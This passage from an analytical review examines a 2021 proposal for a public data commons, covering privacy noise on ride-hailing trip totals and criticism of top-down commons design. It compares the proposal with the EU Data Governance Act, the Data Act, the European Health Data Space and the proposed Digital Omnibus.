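Trip records are personal data, so the city first needs a law that allows this use and is necessary and proportionate. The commons could then require the firm to take part. The city, the firm, its drivers and its passengers would agree on the rules and seek consensus on strategic decisions. The design does not specify who appoints the representatives, how many seats each group gets or what happens if they cannot agree. If consensus means unanimity, the firm, which has already refused to join, can block the project.

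The firm keeps the trip records. An approved program counts trips by district and hour, adds noise and releases only the totals. If the noise typically changes a total by about 10, a total of 340 trips from the hospital to the eastern suburbs is still useful for planning buses, but the noise hides a total of 2, which might be two nurses going home. With a standard type of noise at this level, adding or removing one trip changes the probability of any published total by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. Someone who makes the same trip every night needs more noise for the same protection. Zygmuntowski and his co-authors do not discuss who would check that the firm's records are complete.

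Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz want the cost of access to depend on a user's means and purpose. A city or a university might therefore pay little, while a company that sells a route planner would pay more and accept a licence that returns some of its gains to the public. They do not specify who funds the commons or whether firms receive compensation for data they have to supply.

Suppose a consultancy with access to the commons runs repeated queries to find out which drivers meet at a union office. It would have had to submit an impact assessment beforehand, and an audit of its queries should expose the pattern. The commons would fine it, increase the fine for repeat offences and eventually bar it. The size of the fines, the legal power to impose them and the route of appeal remain undecided. Misuse by the city would be harder to punish. If the city's transport department passed information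 to tax inspectors, the commons would have to sanction a public body that helps to run it, and the design includes no independent enforcer.

A commons is an elaborate way to get data for night buses alone, because the city could require the firm to supply the totals as a condition of its operating licence. The commons would be worth its cost only if the trip data had many other uses.

### Blueprints and missing communities

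Fia and van Maanen (2025), in *Through thick and thin*, criticise ideal models that prescribe from above how people should govern themselves, and they include the 2021 article by Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz among them. They add that many researchers have turned Ostrom's principles directly into blueprints, although she warned against it. Their footnote on this point cites other works, including *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (2021), by Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues. The criticism still applies to Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz, whose table turns five of the principles into a list of tools. Their design is arguably more top-down than the framework by Ruhaak and colleagues, because it starts with a public intervention rather than with a group of people who decide to govern data together.

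Fia and van Maanen also complain that writers on data commons rarely define the community they mean. A "thick" community has close ties, mutual aid and shared values, while members of a "thin" one deal with each other briefly or by contract. Fia and van Maanen use "community-washing" for policies that attribute solidarity to a group that lacks it. Their example is Sidewalk Toronto, where a plan for city-wide data governance failed after treating different communities as having the same interests and needs.

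Zygmuntowski and his co-authors largely avoid this mistake, since they write about stakeholders and rely more on trust in institutions than on fellow feeling. But the passengers of a ride-hailing firm are barely a community, and someone still has to choose who speaks for them. The *Primer* does not solve this problem. Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski require a "defined community" but admit that defining it is often difficult.

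Ostrom herself gives the best reply to the charge of working from above. In a debate that Fia and van Maanen recount, she explained that government policy can help the users of a resource to cooperate, and that a sense of community may develop later as a result. A public body can therefore found a commons without ruling out self-government. The critics' other arguments also support a public role. Fia and van Maanen warn against overestimating people's capacity to organise. Passengers who have never met, for example, are unlikely to found a data commons on their own. Purtova and van Maanen do not want grassroots schemes to become "bandaids" where public regulation fails, although they are thinking more of state regulation than of a public commons.

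This reply justifies a public body starting the commons, but not keeping control of it. The people affected would need to be able to change the rules later and to organise against the commons if it served them badly. The right to organise is one of the three principles the 2021 design leaves out.

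## The Data Governance Act, later EU law and how the article has been cited

The EU adopted the Data Governance Act in May 2022 and has applied it since September 2023. It has four main parts:

- Public bodies hold data that they cannot simply publish, because the data are personal or contain other people's trade secrets or intellectual property. The Act sets conditions for reusing such data, for example in anonymised form or inside a secure computing environment. It does not oblige any public body to grant access.
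- Data intermediaries connect people or companies that have data with those who want to use them. They must notify a national authority, run the service through a separate legal entity and stay neutral. A firm that brokers data from tractors, for example, may not use them for crop forecasts of its own.
- Data altruism means giving data voluntarily for a purpose in the general interest. Non-profit organisations that collect such data can register and use an official label.
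- The European Data Innovation Board, a group of experts, advises the Commission and helps national authorities to apply the rules consistently.

Zygmuntowski and colleagues share the Commission's aim of getting more use out of data while protecting rights, but they object that its plans "overemphasise private value creation" and rely on competition between intermediaries. They want public authorities to create an institution and set standards first, and then invite companies and citizens to govern it together. The Commission instead wrote rules for intermediaries that others had founded or might found.

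The objection applies much more to the rules on intermediaries than to the rest of the Act, because data altruism serves the general interest by definition and public bodies decide on the reuse of their own protected data. Still, the adopted text differs from the authors' model on every point that matters to them.

| | Public data commons | Data Governance Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Public bodies set and enforce the rules, and other stakeholders take part in governance | Whoever holds the data decides whether to share them; national authorities supervise the intermediaries |
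| Who benefits? | The public first, partly through licences that return some of the gains | Mainly the parties to each exchange, except in data altruism |
| Is sharing compulsory? | It can be | No |

The Act counts data cooperatives as intermediaries but has no category for a public data commons. It exempts public bodies' data-sharing services from the rules on intermediaries if those services do not aim to establish commercial relationships. A city could therefore set up a commons without breaking the Act, but a ride-hailing firm could still refuse to supply its trip data.

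Only 27 intermediaries were registered in November 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), although the Commission had expected a market of 100 to 150. Almost all the stakeholders it consulted found it hard to make money from neutral brokering without selling extra services. This gives some support to Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz, because an institution that has to be neutral and cannot earn enough from its customers may need public money.

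The Commission concludes nearly the opposite, that its own restrictions hold the market back. There are also more mundane explanations. Six member states had not notified the Commission of a supervisory authority by November 2025, 18 months after it opened infringement proceedings against 18 member states, and few potential customers know that such services exist. The low number shows that the Act has not created the market the Commission wanted, but not whether the remedy is a public institution or lighter rules.

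### The European Public Data Commons and the Data Act

In February 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the Data Act, with a chapter on public bodies' access to data held by companies. Three months later Zygmuntowski tried to get a public data commons into it. Open Future's *Public data commons* (2022), a policy brief he wrote with Alek Tarkowski, Paul Keller and Francesco Vogelezang, cites the 2021 article three times, once for its central proposal. This is a new EU body, the European Public Data Commons, which would work as follows:

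1. A public body asks for a company's data for a purpose such as public health, education or climate policy.
2. A national authority applies a public interest test. It checks that the purpose meets a legal definition of public interest, that the request is proportionate and, where relevant, that the company can supply the data in anonymised or pseudonymised form.
3. The company sends the data to the European Public Data Commons and receives compensation for its costs plus a reasonable margin.
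4. The commons passes the data on to the public body and also combines them with data from other requests.
5. Other public bodies, researchers, non-governmental organisations and smaller companies can then apply to use the pooled data for public interest goals.

Public emergencies would follow a simpler route, with companies supplying data free of charge and public bodies deleting them afterwards.

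The brief fills some of the gaps in the 2021 design. Under it, companies know what they will be paid, and an authority other than the one that wants the data checks the request. But it moves away from the article's preference for leaving data where they are and sending algorithms to them. Collecting data in one European body makes them easier to combine, but a leak would expose more.

The public interest test is also loosely defined so far. Tarkowski and his co-authors accept that different publics understand the public interest differently, and they leave a precise definition to democratic deliberation and the law's implementation. That is a reasonable view of who should decide, but a company could not yet predict which requests would pass the test.

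The Commission had considered a fairly similar option, which would have let public bodies request data for any "duly justified purpose", but it chose a narrower one. Open Future calls this a largely political decision, because the supporting studies had failed to quantify the social benefits of the broader option. That criticism of the studies is fair, but the missing figures do not show that the benefits would have exceeded the costs.

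The Data Act, which the EU adopted in December 2023, lets public bodies demand data only in cases of "exceptional need" and does not create a European Public Data Commons. In a public emergency, such as a pandemic or a flood, a public body can request data that it cannot obtain in time by other means, including personal data if necessary. All but small companies must supply this data free of charge.

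Outside emergencies, the conditions are much stricter. The public body can request only non-personal data, and only if it lacks specific data for a public interest task laid down in law, such as producing official statistics. It must have exhausted its other options, which normally include buying the data at market rates. Small companies are exempt, and others can usually claim compensation.

A city that is planning night buses would get little from these rules. Trip records are personal data. Even if the firm's totals for each district count as non-personal, the city would need a suitable legal task and would have to try to buy the totals first.

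The public body must also erase the data once it no longer needs them. It can share them with non-profit researchers and statistical offices for compatible purposes, but it cannot build a permanent collection for later users. This protects companies and the people the data describe from unforeseen uses. It also prevents much of what a commons is meant to do, because another city with a similar question has to start again.

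### Health data

EU law on health data comes much closer to the 2021 model. Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which set up the European Health Data Space, entered into force in March 2025. It covers patients' access to their own records and "secondary use", the reuse of health data for purposes such as research and policymaking. Most of the rules on secondary use apply from March 2029.

Public and private holders of health data, such as hospitals and makers of medical devices, will have to supply the data that a permit covers, although the smallest firms are generally exempt. Each member state designates one or more health data access bodies, which decide on applications for permits and can allow uses such as scientific research, official statistics and the training of algorithms. The Regulation prohibits other uses, including marketing and decisions to raise someone's insurance premium.

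A researcher who receives a permit works with anonymised or, where necessary, pseudonymised data inside a secure processing environment and can take out only results that contain no personal data. The researcher must also publish the results. If a user breaks the rules, the access body can revoke the permit and bar the user from access for up to five years. Fines are also possible.

Much of this matches the tools that Zygmuntowski and colleagues proposed: checks before access, computing that keeps the data in place, and sanctions that vary with the offence. A cross-border network will link the national bodies, similar to the federation of national repositories they suggest. The case for public stewardship is also strongest for health records.

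The match is weaker on how value and control are shared. Fees have to reflect the cost of providing the data, and member states may reduce them for users such as public bodies and university researchers. But a drug company that profits from what it learns does not have to share the profit with the public. Access bodies have to cooperate with representatives of patients and other stakeholders, but those representatives have no vote on permits, so the arrangement is closer to a licensing authority than to the shared governance of the 2021 design.

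It also lets patients opt out of secondary use without giving a reason, a right that the 2021 design does not spell out. Member states may make exceptions for some important public purposes. The opt-out gives individuals more control than a purely institutional model would, but if a patient opts out and her brother does not, his genetic data still reveal something about her.

These similarities are not evidence that the article influenced the Regulation. A 2019 Finnish law had already created Findata, a single authority that issues permits to reuse health and social data, and the Commission's expert group had called for companies to share more data in 2020. The Regulation does show that EU lawmakers will accept compulsory sharing under public control in at least one sector. Whether it works will become clear only after 2029.

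### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. It would repeal the Data Governance Act and move its remaining provisions into the Data Act. Intermediaries could choose whether to register and use the official label, and they would no longer need a separate legal entity. Public bodies could demand companies' data only in connection with public emergencies.

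None of this is law as of December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments of the member states had agreed on their position on 21 October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027. The Council and the Parliament can negotiate a final text only after that.

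The rules on intermediaries may still change. In June, two parliamentary committees included new provisions on intermediaries in a joint draft report, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Data Governance Act and the Data Act's wider rules on access stay in force until the EU adopts a final text.

The Commission mainly wants to cut costs. It puts the overhead of a separate legal entity at about €40,000 a year for a typical intermediary. It estimates that dropping the requirement would save €6 million a year across the EU and bring in 21 to 36 new providers. For both estimates, it assumes there are 150 existing intermediaries. For the 27 that had registered, the same calculation gives savings of about €1.1 million a year and four to six new providers.

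The cost per firm is also uncertain. One mid-sized company told the European Commission that splitting off its intermediation business would cost more than €1 million in overheads. The Commission concedes that voluntary registration could reduce oversight, transparency and users' trust. It expects the damage to be limited because the market is small, but the reform is meant to make that market grow.

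The Commission's reasons for limiting public access are weaker. Companies that hold data, especially large companies and business associations, complained that "exceptional need" was too broad and wanted the rules to focus on emergencies. But the Data Act had applied for less than ten weeks when the Commission made its proposal. The Commission acknowledges in the same staff document that evidence of the Act's effects was not yet available. It had hardly any record of actual requests from public bodies and was responding to companies' fears about future ones.

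EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights organisations, argues that the Omnibus shifts control towards companies that hold data, at the expense of public oversight and individual rights. It objects to narrower public access, lighter safeguards for intermediaries and data altruism, and new grounds on which companies could refuse to share data from connected devices. Its complaint about public access is close to the view of Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz (2021) that the law neglects the public interest. However, they doubt that competing intermediaries are the right model at all, whereas EDRi wants to keep strong rules for them.

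One part of the Omnibus resembles the 2021 article's proposal that the cost of access should depend on the user's means. It would let public bodies charge very large companies more for reusing public data, or attach special conditions. However, the Commission's aim is to protect smaller competitors rather than to return profits to the public. In its consultation, 42% of respondents supported such special treatment and 33% opposed it.

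### Who cites the article, and for what

The 2021 article has been used most clearly in policy proposals, and Zygmuntowski wrote or co-wrote the clearest examples. He developed the idea in both the 2022 brief and the *Data Commons Primer*. These proposals are good evidence of how his thinking developed, but weaker evidence that others have taken up the idea.

Open Future has since turned to data storage. In *Sovereign data commons and public data infrastructure*, Keller and Singh (2026) propose public storage for digitised cultural heritage, research results, language resources and administrative data. Museums and archives often digitise their collections with project money and cannot afford to store the files once that money runs out. Some then accept storage from a commercial provider in return for preferential or exclusive access.

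Keller also co-wrote the 2022 brief, but the new one does not cite the 2021 article. The new brief's three pillars (rules for access, collective governance and public value) are much the same as the themes of the *Primer*, so some of the thinking remains. But it drops the compulsory part, so companies would not have to hand over anything. The institutions that contribute data would have a say in proportion to their participation.

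Keller and Singh also give rough cost estimates, which the 2021 article does not. Storage would probably cost tens of millions of euros a year, and the core team would have about 20 people. Their plan looks easier to carry out because it uses data that public institutions already hold, but for that reason it would not help a city that needs a company's records.

Other authors cite the article in passing for its points about European values or about balancing data protection against other interests, as in a 2023 paper co-written by Stefano Calzati and a 2025 paper in the journal *Data & Policy* on the common European data space. These citations show that people working on EU data policy know the article, but they do not assess its argument for a public institution.

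Van Maanen and colleagues are more critical in their 2024 glossary entry on data commons. They write that most contributions to the debate belong to EU policy discussions and presuppose that collective governance will bring all sorts of benefits to society, and they name the 2021 article as an example. This criticism is partly fair. Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz argue at length that markets and individual rights fall short, but their evidence that a commons would do better comes mostly from cases of scientists sharing research data. They conclude from these cases that data commons are "both effective and sustainable", but admit that a commons for society as a whole would be a different undertaking.

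The glossary entry also distinguishes the use-value of data (what they contribute to a project people care about) from their exchange-value (what someone will pay for them). Van Maanen and colleagues doubt that a commons designed mainly to increase the exchange of data can change an economy that treats data as a commodity. This doubt applies to the 2021 article because it counts more sharing as a success in itself. But the article's rules also limit who may use data and for what purpose, and a commons that enforced those limits might sometimes have to share less.
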